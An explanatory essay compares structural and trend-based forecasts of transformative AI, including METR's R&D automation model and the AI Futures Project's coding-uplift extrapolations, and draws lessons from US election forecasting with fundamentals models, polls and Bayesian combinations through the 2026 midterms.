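# Forecasting transformative AI from its inputs and from its trends, with lessons from election models

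## Two ways to forecast transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The research group Epoch AI built a forecasting model around a definition of this kind in 2023, and many other researchers have tried to predict when such AI will arrive. Most of them start from one of two kinds of evidence. Some build structural models, in which they project the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, money and researchers' work, and calculate what those resources will produce. Others use trend extrapolation, in which they fit a curve to what AI systems have been able to do so far and extend it without modelling the cause.

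The fairly narrow question of when AI will be able to do nearly all the coding at an AI company shows how the two differ in practice.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, presents a structural model with eight parameters. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that the human workforce doubles every year over the same period. Better software initially makes each unit of computing five times as productive each year. The model uses these inputs to calculate the share of AI research and development (R&D) tasks that AI can do, which Kwa put at between a quarter and a half in January 2026. As the share rises, human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, which speeds up research and raises the share further. The median simulation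 reaches 99% in 2032.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast from a trend. Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help, so they track uplift minus one and assume that it grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling of uplift minus one every five months, and a required uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

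The four-year gap has several sources. Kwa's 99% refers to AI R&D as a whole, because the model does not separate coding from the judgement that research requires. Kwa also deliberately chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never takes over quite all of the work. The trend answer depends heavily on its starting point. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement that draws on an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic, where the average answer was 4x, and on a METR study that measured 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR itself thought too low. With a starting point of 1.2x, the same arithmetic gives about 33 months, or spring 2029.

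### The quantities involved

Forecasters measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the number of FLOP used to train an AI model. Ten thousand chips, each running $10^{15}$ operations a second, would take about twelve days to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2023. Regulators have also set thresholds in FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite one of $10^{25}$ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and one of $10^{26}$ in the United States' AI Diffusion Framework.

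Algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance. At Kwa's rate of 5x a year, a result that took $10^{25}$ FLOP in January 2026 would take $2 \times 10^{24}$ a year later. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a developer's physical compute grows 2.6-fold in a year and its methods become five times as efficient, its effective compute grows 13-fold. On a logarithmic scale, well over half of that growth comes from the methods. Researchers find the methods' contribution harder to measure than the growth in physical compute. METR lists two main uncertainties behind its date: the measurement of algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into automated work.

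Research labour is the work of the people who design, program and interpret experiments. In Kwa's projection, a company with 1,000 such people at the start of 2026 would have 8,000 at the start of 2029, and the number would then grow by only 10% a year. AI systems add to this labour once they can do some of the tasks.

These three quantities and the investment that pays for them are the fundamentals of AI, the underlying drivers of the outcome. The trend approach uses indicators, which are repeated measurements of how far AI has come. The most familiar is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by, for example, the percentage a model solves. Because any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy, Epoch AI combines many into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading systems at 161 on this scale, rising by 15 points a year. Another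 common indicator is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human would take. Revenue can also serve as an indicator.

Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it predicts. It was about six years for Kwa's February 2026 forecast and 21 months for Kokotajlo's August forecast. An error in a growth rate compounds over the lead time. If a quantity grows 4-fold a year and the forecaster assumes 5-fold, the forecast is 25% too high after one year and nearly four times the true value after six.

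### Why growth looks like a straight line

Most charts in this field have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts. The step from 1 to 10, for example, is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Forecasters call a tenfold step an order of magnitude.

Suppose a quantity starts at $C_0$ and grows by the same factor $g$ every year. After $t$ years it equals $C_0 g^t$, and taking logarithms gives

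$$\log_{10} C(t) = \log_{10} C_0 + t \log_{10} g.$$

This is the equation of a straight line with slope $\log_{10} g$. Compute that grows 2.6-fold a year goes from 1 to 2.6, then 6.8, then 17.6. The amount added grows each year, but the line on the logarithmic chart always rises by the same 0.415 of an order of magnitude a year.

The slope also determines the doubling time, which is $\log 2 / \log g$ years for a quantity that grows by a factor of $g$ each year. Growth of 2.6x a year means doubling every 8.7 months, and a doubling time of five months means growth of about 5.3x a year. Small revisions to the doubling time can move a forecast date considerably. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Ten doublings take 55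 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one.

The choice of what to plot also matters. In Kokotajlo's extrapolation, coding uplift at five-month intervals is 2x, 3x, 5x, 9x and 17x. The ratio between successive figures rises towards two, so a chart of uplift itself would curve upwards for the first year or so, even on a logarithmic axis. Subtracting one from each figure gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which form a straight line on that axis. A line stays straight only while the quantity grows by the same multiple each year. Kwa's compute projection bends after 2029, when its growth rate starts to fall.

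### Which milestone?

"Nearly all the coding" is too vague to forecast, so the AI Futures Project defines a milestone called the Automated Coder. It is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, though those engineers may still be useful.

The same group defines two further milestones beyond it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is harder to place in this sequence because it is defined by its effects on the world. Epoch AI's 2023 model uses a stand-in, the ability to produce scientific work that a human judge cannot tell from an expert's. The model dates the arrival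 of transformative AI to the year when effective compute passes the amount this ability is likely to need, even if the technology is not yet widely used.

The choice of milestone can shift the forecast by years even when the forecaster and the evidence stay the same. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts for two kinds of "parity", a term borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. AI has reached parity in a domain when its users would be better off firing all the humans who work there than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt's median was early 2031 for parity in AI R&D, and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including mining, manufacturing and construction. Cotra's medians for two similar milestones were early 2030 and mid-2032. Smaller changes in wording also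 affect the forecast. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity in AI R&D by the end of 2028, but about a 26% chance of full automation, which means that firing all the humans would slow the work by only about 5%.

Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's overstates the expected wait between them. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and these long tails add up and push the later median further out. Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart, but Redwood Research gives a median wait of only about 1.75 years between them if parity comes before 2035.

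By late 2026 much of the public disagreement was about milestones. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main new evidence was a METR report on how fast research was accelerating inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of the first milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the step from the first milestone to the second. Tadepalli argued that faster AI research is evidence about the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly doubt what comes after that, for instance because data from other fields may be slow to collect. The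 objection is limited but sound, because forecasting transformative AI from a forecast of the Automated Coder requires a further argument about the steps in between, which data on coding cannot provide.

Forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay the predicted event without proving the forecast wrong.

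### The election parallel

Election forecasters have used two similar methods for decades. Some predict the vote from fundamentals, chiefly the state of the economy and whether the governing party or president is standing again. Others rely on polls of how voters currently lean. Compute, investment and research labour correspond to the fundamentals, while benchmarks, uplift and revenue correspond to the polls. How much to trust each kind of evidence depends largely on how far away the election is, which makes the comparison useful for AI, where lead times run from months to decades. The comparison is imperfect because AI forecasters are trying to predict the date of an event, whereas an election's date is fixed and only its winner is unknown. Elections also recur, so forecasters can check their methods against dozens of past results.

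### Mixed forecasts

Most published AI forecasts combine structural modelling with trend extrapolation. Epoch AI's 2023 model multiplies projected spending by the computing power that a dollar buys, adjusts for algorithmic progress and compares the total with the amount required for transformative AI. This structure is causal, but each of those inputs is extrapolated from historical trends, and Epoch AI describes the model as "fundamentally extrapolative". *GATE* (2025), from the same group, includes more of the causal chain. Investment raises effective compute, which automates work, and the resulting economic growth feeds back into investment.

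The AI Futures Project mixes the methods differently. Its full model projects compute and labour and simulates how automation speeds up research, but it relies on a trend indicator to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The group has used time horizon, coding uplift and revenue as indicators, and in August 2026 all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because all three versions use the same projections of compute and labour, and an error in those projections would shift all three dates together.

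Even effective compute is partly a trend indicator, because calculating it requires a benchmark or some other measure of capability. To establish that a new method is five times as efficient, for example, researchers must show that it reaches the same performance with a fifth of the compute.

The two methods therefore differ in degree, according to how much of the causal chain the forecaster models before extrapolating a trend. Modelling more of the chain does not necessarily make the forecast date later. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues compared their full model with several simple extrapolations, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the full model gave a median of February 2027, partly because it includes the further speedup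 that more automation would bring.

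## How accurate fundamentals and polls are at different distances from an election

Forecasters have published statistical models of US presidential elections since the late 1970s, so both fundamentals and polls now have a track record. Fundamentals forecasts usually appear months before the vote and do not reliably improve as it approaches. Polls are inaccurate early in the campaign and much more accurate in its last weeks. Even then, they can miss by several points, often in the same direction in most states.

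### Building a fundamentals forecast

Most fundamentals models assume that voters reward the governing party for good times and punish it for bad ones. The economist Ray Fair published an early version in 1978, using presidential elections from 1916 onwards. Fair (2026) recalls in *Explaining and Predicting the Two-Party Mid-Term House Vote Share* that the tests suggested voters judge only the party in power, by inflation and growth in output per person, and do not compare it with the opposition's last time in office. The models only require some swing voters to vote this way.

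The political scientist Alan Abramowitz built a simpler model, called Time for Change, with three inputs: economic growth, the president's approval rating and how long the president's party has held the White House. To build such a model, a forecaster records the inputs and the result for each past election. A regression then finds the weights that bring the calculated results as close as possible to the real ones. Another political scientist, Drew Linzer, fitted the model for the 2012 election and obtained

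$$V = 51.5 + 0.6\,G + 0.1\,A - 4.3\,T.$$

Here $V$ is the governing party's percentage of the votes cast for the two main parties. $G$ is the annual rate of economic growth in the second quarter of election year, and $A$ is the president's net approval in June (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove). $T$ is 1 if the governing party has held the White House for two or more terms and 0 otherwise.

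Suppose growth is 2%, net approval is −10 and the party has had two terms. The equation gives 51.5 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 4.3 = 47.4, a clear defeat. The two-term penalty has the largest effect here, and it would take about seven extra points of growth to cancel it.

Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, calculated that a model with typical predictors should have a 95% interval of about seven points either side of its national forecast. In this example, the interval runs from 40.4 (a landslide defeat) to 54.4 (a comfortable win). If the errors are normally distributed, the governing party has about a 23% chance of winning more votes than its opponent.

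Other forecasters chose different inputs. Fair's presidential equation has seven variables, including three measures of growth. The economist Douglas Hibbs uses only two, economic growth and military deaths. Alfred Cuzán adds federal spending, and Helmut Norpoth leaves out the economy and relies on primary elections and earlier votes. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) lists the forecasts that all five published before each presidential election from 2004 to 2016. The table gives the last one from each model, as the Democratic percentage of the two-party vote.

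| Model | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramowitz | 46.3 | 54.3 | 50.6 | 48.6 |
| Cuzán | 48.8 | 52.0 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| Fair | 42.3 | 51.9 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Hibbs | 46.9 | 53.8 | 47.5 | 53.9 |
| Norpoth | 45.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 47.5 |
| Average of the five | 45.9 | 52.4 | 49.3 | 48.4 |
| Result | 48.8 | 53.7 | 52.0 | 51.1 |

The most accurate model was Cuzán's in 2004, Hibbs's in 2008, Norpoth's in 2012 and Abramowitz's in 2016, so the best model in one election was never the best in the next. In 2016 the highest and lowest of the five models' forecasts were almost ten points apart.

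Fair updated the forecast every few months. The first forecasts for these four elections, issued 21 to 24 months ahead, missed by 2.9 points on average, while the last ones, issued within days of the vote, missed by 4.6. Four elections are too few to prove that the equation becomes less accurate as an election approaches, but two years of new economic data evidently did not help. New data can correct a model's inputs, but they cannot fix wrong weights or add factors that the modeller left out.

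### Poll error and lead time

Polls ask people how they would vote if the election were held today. An early poll can miss the result either because people change their minds before the vote or because the poll misjudged opinion when it was taken. Only the first source of error shrinks as the election approaches.

For midterm elections, when voters choose Congress but not the president, it is possible to put rough numbers on both. The usual measure is the generic ballot, a question about which party's candidate the respondent would support for the House of Representatives. According to The Economist, the president's party has seen its share of the two-party vote on this question move by an average of 1.7 points over the last 190 days of each midterm campaign since 1994. As for the second source, Morris (2026), who runs a polling newsletter, puts the typical miss of final polls since 1998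 at 2.8 points. That figure refers to the margin between the parties. A one-point error in a party's share changes the margin by two points, so the miss is about 1.4 points of vote share. If the two sources are independent, they combine to

$$\sqrt{1.7^2 + 1.4^2} \approx 2.2$$

points at 190 days, against 1.4 on the eve of the vote. This is a rough estimate, partly because Morris's figure also covers races for the Senate and for governor. Some of the movement is also predictable, since the average shift is 1.3 points towards the party that does not hold the White House. The Economist's own midterm model allows for this drift.

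Presidential polls can move a long way before an election. In July 1988, after the Democratic convention, a Gallup poll put Michael Dukakis 17 points ahead of George H. W. Bush, but Dukakis lost by nearly 8 points in November. Linzer (2013), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, notes that early polls correlate much less strongly with the result than polls taken just before the vote. He also cites work by Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien, who attributed half or more of the variation in polls during a campaign to sampling error, the chance differences between one group of respondents and the next.

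Averaging many polls removes most of that noise, and averages taken late in a campaign have sometimes been very accurate. Linzer (2014) recounts in *The Future of Election Forecasting* that towards the end of the 2012 campaign, analysts who combined public polls expected Barack Obama to win every state he had won in 2008 except Indiana and North Carolina, with Florida too close to call. They were right, while most pundits called the race a toss-up.

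Averaging polls does not help when most pollsters err in the same direction. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (Branstetter, Chian and colleagues, 2024) compared state polls with results over two decades. The polls leaned towards the Republicans in 2008 and 2012 and towards the Democrats in the decade that followed, so a correction based on 2012 would have made the 2016 forecast worse.

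### Why polls swing when results are predictable

If the economy and the parties' time in office go a long way towards settling the result, it is odd that voters' answers swing so much during the campaign. Andrew Gelman and Gary King took up this puzzle in a 1993 article, *Why are American presidential election campaign polls so variable when votes are so predictable?*

Their explanation is based on what voters know at each stage. In spring and summer the fundamentals are already in place, but most people have not yet thought hard about the choice or connected the fundamentals to the candidates. They answer pollsters anyway, drawing on whatever has been in the news, so a party convention can move the polls by many points. Over the following months people learn where the candidates stand and how this fits with their own party loyalty, their political views and their sense of how the country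 is doing. By November they vote on what Gelman and King call their "enlightened preferences".

On this account, polls should drift towards the fundamentals forecast as the vote nears, and forecasters should give little weight to a sudden lead in July. But the campaign would still matter. Fundamentals can predict the result only because both sides normally have the money and coverage to inform voters, so a badly one-sided campaign could produce an upset. Brookings' *Forecasting the Presidential Election* similarly says that the state of the economy, incumbency advantages and voters' leanings towards the candidates are in place before the autumn campaign starts.

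Later research suggests that some of the swings reflect changes in who responds to polls rather than changes of mind. Graefe cites a 2016 study by Gelman and others which found that campaign events can affect people's willingness to respond. For example, a candidate's supporters may stop answering pollsters' calls after a bad week. Both explanations are reasons to discount sudden swings, but they call for different remedies. Pollsters can partly correct for missing supporters by weighting the sample by party or past vote, but weighting can't show them what an undecided respondent will think in November.

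### Experts, polls and fundamentals, 2004–2016

Graefe compared fundamentals, polls and human judgement. Between 2004 and 2016, the PollyVote research project repeatedly asked panels of mostly political scientists to predict the presidential vote, and collected 452 usable forecasts. Graefe matched each forecast with that day's RealClearPolitics polling average, a plain average of recent polls, and with the average of the five fundamentals models in the table above.

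The polls missed the two-party vote by 1.5 points on average, the experts by 1.6 and the fundamentals by 3.2. Most of the expert forecasts (62%) were on the correct side of the polling average, but many overshot the result. Overall, 56% of the expert forecasts were further from the result than the polls were.

Fundamentals did worst in three of the four elections. The exception was 2008, when the polls did worse. The five-model average leaned towards the Republicans in all four elections, which may reflect a shared flaw, although four elections could lean the same way by chance. The fundamentals were still useful because their errors differed from those of the polls, and averaging all three sources cut the error to 1.2 points.

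These figures do not show which method is better at long range, because they pool surveys taken from about eleven months before the vote to its eve, and more than 70% of those surveys come from 2012 and 2016. Graefe also cites earlier research that ranked polls among the least accurate methods when taken weeks or months ahead.

### The elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024

In 2016 the final national polling averages put Hillary Clinton three to four points ahead, and she won the popular vote by 2.1. The fundamentals average gave the Democrats 48.4% of the vote, which was 2.7 points too low, an error of more than five points on the margin. Four of the five models had Trump ahead in the popular vote. He lost it but became president because presidents are elected state by state through the Electoral College. Those modellers got credit for naming the winner even though their popular vote forecasts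 were wrong.

The standard equation failed in 2020, during the pandemic. US output fell at an annual rate of about 30% in the second quarter, and Trump's net approval was around −15. With those inputs, Linzer's version of Time for Change gives 51.5 − 18 − 1.5, or 32% of the two-party vote. Trump received 47.7%. The regression's estimate of the effect of growth came from ordinary booms and recessions, not from a collapse that the government had partly ordered and that relief payments cushioned. Abramowitz saw the problem in advance and dropped the growth term for that election, which was sensible but relied on judgement from outside the model. The polls were also wrong, but by much less. The final averages had Joe Biden about eight points ahead, and he won by 4.5. That is an error of about two points in vote share, compared with almost 16 for the unadjusted equation.

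In 2024 growth was about 3% and Biden's net approval was about −20, so the equation predicts 51.3% for the Democrats. Kamala Harris received 49.2%. The equation can't represent a president withdrawing in July and the vice-president running instead. Final polls had Harris about one point ahead, and she lost by 1.5, so they overestimated her vote share by a little over one point. Late polls were therefore more accurate than the fundamentals in all three elections, but they had the advantage of being taken months later.

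### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats gained nine Senate seats and won the chamber 56–44. Two days after the vote, Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, projected that they would hold 255 to 260 of the 435 House seats. The Republicans, who had won 220 in 2024, would therefore lose 40 to 45.

Several academics had forecast the result from fundamentals. Seth Masket, a political scientist, set out one such equation in *GOP on track for a thumpin*, on the newsletter smotus:

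$$\text{seat change} = -49.9 + 5.3\,G + 1.2\,P - 0.2\,S.$$

$G$ is now growth in real disposable income, $P$ is the percentage who approve of the president and $S$ is the number of House seats the president's party holds. With growth of 0.4%, approval of 39% and 218 seats, the predicted loss for the president's party is about 45 seats. Masket's published forecast in May was a Democratic gain of 46 seats, according to Political Wire's *Economic Fundamentals Point to Big Blue Wave* (2026).

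*Updating the Fundamentals* (Quinn, Brush and Smith, 2026) used an older seat-change model that also includes presidential approval. *Political Economy Forecasts* (Tien and Lewis-Beck, 2026) started from approval, income growth and the president's term, then adjusted for local conditions, candidate quality and time in office. *Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data* (Whiteley, 2026) used only the economy and the history of congressional elections since the Civil War, with no polls of any kind.

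| Forecast | Republican House losses | Republican Senate losses |
|---|---|---|
| Masket | 46 | not forecast |
| Quinn and colleagues | 42 | 9 |
| Tien and Lewis-Beck | 17–33 | 6–7 |
| Whiteley | 22 | 0 |
| Result | 40–45 | 9 |

Quinn and colleagues were almost exactly right about both chambers, but nobody could have known beforehand which of these forecasts to believe. The University of Michigan's CPS Blog lists 20 midterms since 1938 in which the president's party lost House seats, and the average loss was 32. Guessing 32 without any model would have been more accurate than Whiteley's forecast and would have matched the more pessimistic end of Tien and Lewis-Beck's range.

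Not all of these forecasts were stable. According to the same blog, in October 2025 Lewis-Beck and Tien's model predicted a loss of 28 seats, and by February 2026 it predicted a loss of 49 because Trump's approval had fallen. Approval ratings also come from polls, although they measure opinion of the president rather than voting intentions. Both of the forecasts that came close on the House relied on approval ratings, so their success does not show that economic data alone would have been enough.

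The polls correctly showed the Democrats ahead but underestimated their margin. Silver Bulletin's generic-ballot average had them leading by 6.6 points on 8 September (Bitecofer 2026, *Want to Know What Happens in November?*) and by 8.9 on election day (Rothschild 2026, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*). Morris later expected a final margin of about 14 points. Against that estimate, the error fell from roughly seven points to five over eight weeks. Polling error is expected to shrink as an election approaches, but most of it remained on election day.

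Across all the races Morris examined, Democrats beat their final polls by an average of 3.5 points, the fourth-largest miss since 1998. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) found that pollsters' average errors in the margin in the six closest Senate races ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. Every error above five points underestimated the Democrats.

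Morris blames the error on turnout estimates. Pollsters have to guess which respondents will vote, and those who relied most on past voting records guessed worst. Among people who told Morris's own poll that they would definitely vote, the Democrats led by 15.2 points, close to the result. Rothschild suggests that pollsters' attempts to correct earlier errors may have contributed. Polls had underestimated Trump three times running, and many pollsters had adjusted their samples to prevent a fourth miss. Morris's data fit the turnout explanation better, though Morris cannot rule out that Trump voters who switched sides were less willing to answer.

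Forecasts from fundamentals made months earlier thus did at least as well as late polls in 2026, provided the forecaster had picked the right model. Masket says that fundamentals usually beat early polls but did not in the previous midterm, in 2022, when the Democrats lost only nine House seats under an unpopular president. Possible reasons include Trump's prominence in that campaign and the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Rasmussen Reports' *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House* describes a generic-ballot model that correctly predicted modest losses that year, so the polls evidently contained information that the economy and the president's approval rating did not.

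### Too few elections

Most of these models use very little data, and Linzer found that the typical presidential forecast is based on 10 to 15 past elections. Lauderdale and Linzer argue that forecasters with so few cases overstate how well the fundamentals predict results, because they generally overlook three sources of uncertainty.

One source of error is the model's weights. The 4.3-point penalty in Time for Change is based on only eight elections between 1952 and 2008 in which the governing party had already held the White House for two or more terms. If the true penalty were 2.3 points, the forecast in the worked example would rise from 47.4 to 49.4 percent, changing the prediction from a clear defeat to a close race.

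Another problem is the choice of inputs. A forecaster with 20 plausible predictors can make 1,140 different models with three inputs each. With only about 15 elections to fit, some of those models will match the past closely by chance. Forecasters say they routinely test their equations on elections left out of the fit. This guards against some errors, but the test is weakened because the forecaster usually knew how those elections had turned out when choosing the inputs.

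The last is the step from votes to victory, where the popular-vote forecasts went wrong in 2016. When Lauderdale and Linzer allowed for all three, using elections from 1952 to 2012, they got the seven-point range given earlier, and about ten points for a single state. Graefe's results suggest that the seven-point range is realistic, since it implies an average miss of about 2.9 points and the fundamentals in Graefe's comparison missed by 3.2.

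Forecasts with narrower ranges have missed badly before. Two months before the 2008 election, one published model gave Barack Obama a 72% chance of winning, another showed a toss-up, and a third gave John McCain an 83% chance. Obama won 53.7% of the two-party vote.

Congressional elections seem to offer more data because each one consists of many separate races. *How Model Choice Obscures Forecast Uncertainty* (Rametta and Hare, 2026) explains why this helps less than it might. Forecasters can use hundreds of Senate races between 2010 and 2024 to estimate how much an incumbent or a state's partisan lean matters. But all races in a given year share the effect of the national mood, so forecasters have only eight years from which to estimate it. Of the 120 reasonable models Rametta and Hare tried, 117 predicted past elections about equally well, yet those 117 put the chance of a Democratic Senate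 in 2026 anywhere from 43% to 58%. The paper's main model predicted 50.5 Democratic seats, with a 90% interval of 45 to 56, and the result was at the interval's upper limit.

The shortage of elections also makes it hard to say which method is better. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood examined the claim that probabilistic forecasts based on polls are better than those based on fundamentals, and found no clear winner in recent presidential elections. They argue that success in other kinds of election does not settle the question, because a model that works well there may not work for the presidency. Presidential elections add only one national result every four years, and by the time enough have accumulated, voters and polling methods may have changed.

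## How election forecasters combine fundamentals with polls

Most well-known presidential forecasts now combine fundamentals with polls. They start from the fundamentals and shift the weight to the polls as the vote approaches. How quickly the weight should shift depends on how far opinion can still move and how wrong the final polls might be, and forecasters disagree about both. In July 2024, two forecasts that drew on much the same polls put Joe Biden's chance of re-election at 53% and 28%.

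### Linzer's model

Several later models build on Linzer's 2013 model, which starts from election day and works backwards. For each state, the forecaster first turns a fundamentals forecast into a bell curve of possible results. To test the model on the 2008 election, Linzer used the Time for Change equation, which forecast that Barack Obama would win 54.3% of the national two-party vote. That was 5.5 points more than John Kerry had won in 2004, so Linzer centred each state's curve 5.5 points above Kerry's share there, with an adjustment for the candidates' home states.

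The forecaster must also choose how wide to make the curve. Linzer's choice amounts to a standard deviation (a typical distance from the centre) of about 5.6 points in an evenly divided state. A rougher forecast, for use until ten weeks before the vote, had one of about 8 points.

The model then describes how opinion reaches the result. It treats opinion as a random walk, which takes a small unpredictable step each day, and runs the walk backwards from election day:

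$$\beta_J \sim N(\text{logit}(h),\, s^2), \qquad \beta_j \sim N(\beta_{j+1},\, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\beta_j$ is a candidate's underlying support in one state on day $j$, and $J$ is election day. $h$ is the fundamentals forecast, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\sigma$ is the size of a typical daily step. The logit function converts shares into log odds, which keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%. The walk runs backwards because forecasters can use the fundamentals to estimate opinion on election day, but not how it will change before then.

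A second random walk, shared by all states and fixed at zero on election day, captures national swings such as the bounce after a convention. If a candidate polls below the fundamentals forecast in almost every state, the model treats part of the gap as a swing that will fade.

Forecasters treat each poll as a noisy measurement of opinion on the day it was taken. In an evenly divided state, sampling error alone gives the result of a 600-person poll a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Because the national swing affects every state, a poll in Florida also provides some information about Indiana, where pollsters published only six surveys between May and August 2008.

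The model calculates the weights from the uncertainty of each source. If a poll has a sampling variance of $v$ (variance is the square of the standard deviation), its variance as an estimate of opinion $k$ days later is $v + k\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the daily change in opinion. This is large months before the vote, so the forecast relies mostly on the fundamentals. It falls close to $v$ in the last days, when the forecast relies mostly on the polls.

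Linzer fed the model the 2008 state polls in the order they appeared. Without polls, the late fundamentals forecast missed the state results by an average of 2.6 points and got the winner wrong in four states. With all the polls included, the average miss was 1.4 points and the model got the winner wrong only in Indiana. Most of the improvement came in the last six weeks. Polls taken four months before the election cut the early forecast's error by only 0.3 points.

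Linzer also tried a cruder starting point, each state's average Democratic share over the previous four elections. Its error started at 4.2 points but also fell to 1.4 by election day. The choice of fundamentals model therefore matters mainly when the election is far off. However, this test covered only one past election, and the model was somewhat overconfident in the last two weeks. Its 90% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the state results in that period, mostly because pollsters had neglected the safe states.

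### What The Economist's model added

Linzer's model allows opinion to change before the vote, but it treats measured opinion on election day as the result, so it doesn't account for errors that most pollsters share. Gelman (2024) points out in *Polling averages and political forecasts* that anyone who reads a polling average as a forecast ignores both these errors and later changes in opinion.

*An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes a version built for The Economist. This version kept the fundamentals prior (the forecast before any polls come in) and the backward random walk. It added corrections for differences between pollsters, between telephone and online polls, and between samples of likely voters and of all adults. It also corrected for changes in who answers polls. Some pollsters balance their samples by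 party and others do not, so a swing that appears only in the unbalanced polls probably reflects a change in who responded rather than a change in opinion.

The larger change was to account for errors that many polls share. The model gives each state's polls a possible bias and correlates these biases across states, so if the polls are wrong in Michigan, they are probably wrong in Wisconsin too. When Heidemanns and colleagues ran the model on the 2016 campaign, it still overrated Hillary Clinton in Michigan, where the state polls were wrong, but with less confidence than simple poll averaging would have.

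Errors shared across states matter most for the chance of winning. *The Comovement of Voter Preferences* (Chernov, Elenev and Song, 2025) combined polls, economic data and betting prices for the 2024 election. On 25 October, its model gave Donald Trump an 84.2% chance of winning. The figure rose to 96.8% when the chances in each state were kept the same but the correlation between states was removed, because an upset would then have needed several separate surprises.

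### How the weight moves

A simplified national example shows how the weights work. In *Bayesian Combination of State Polls and Election Forecasts*, Lock and Gelman (2010) compared Gallup polls from 1952 to 2004 with the election results. After removing sampling error, they found that the variance of the polls around the result increased by about 8 squared percentage points with each additional month before the vote. For the fundamentals, they used Douglas Hibbs's equation, which had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, or a variance of 4.41 squared points.

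If the two errors are unrelated, the most accurate average weights each source by the inverse of its variance. The weight on the polls is then

$$w = \frac{V_F}{V_F + V_P},$$

where $V_F$ is the variance of the fundamentals forecast and $V_P$ that of the polls. Suppose the fundamentals put the governing party at 48% and a polling average of 5,000 respondents puts it at 52%. A sample of that size adds about 0.5 to the polls' variance.

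At 200 days before the election, or about 6.6 months, $V_P$ is roughly 53.1. The weight on the polls is 4.41/57.5, or 8%, and the combined forecast is 48.3%. At 10 days, $V_P$ is about 3.13, so the weight on the polls rises to 58% and the forecast to 50.3%. The party's chance of winning the popular vote rises from about 20% to 60%, although neither the polls nor the fundamentals have changed.

These weights depend on the accuracy of the variances used to calculate them. The 2.1-point figure for the fundamentals looks too small, since Hibbs's forecasts missed by 4.5 points in 2012 and 2.8 in 2016. The calculation also leaves out any error that the final polls share. Each new row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the earlier changes.

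| Assumptions | Weight on polls at 200 days | Weight on polls at 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 8% | 58% |
| Add a 1.4-point error shared by all polls | 7% | 46% |
| Raise the fundamentals error from 2.1 to 3.5 points | 18% | 71% |
| Cut monthly opinion variance from 8 to 1 | 58% | 81% |

The shared polling error matters mostly in the final days, when the polls have few other sources of error. Long before the election, the assumption about opinion has by far the largest effect on the forecast.

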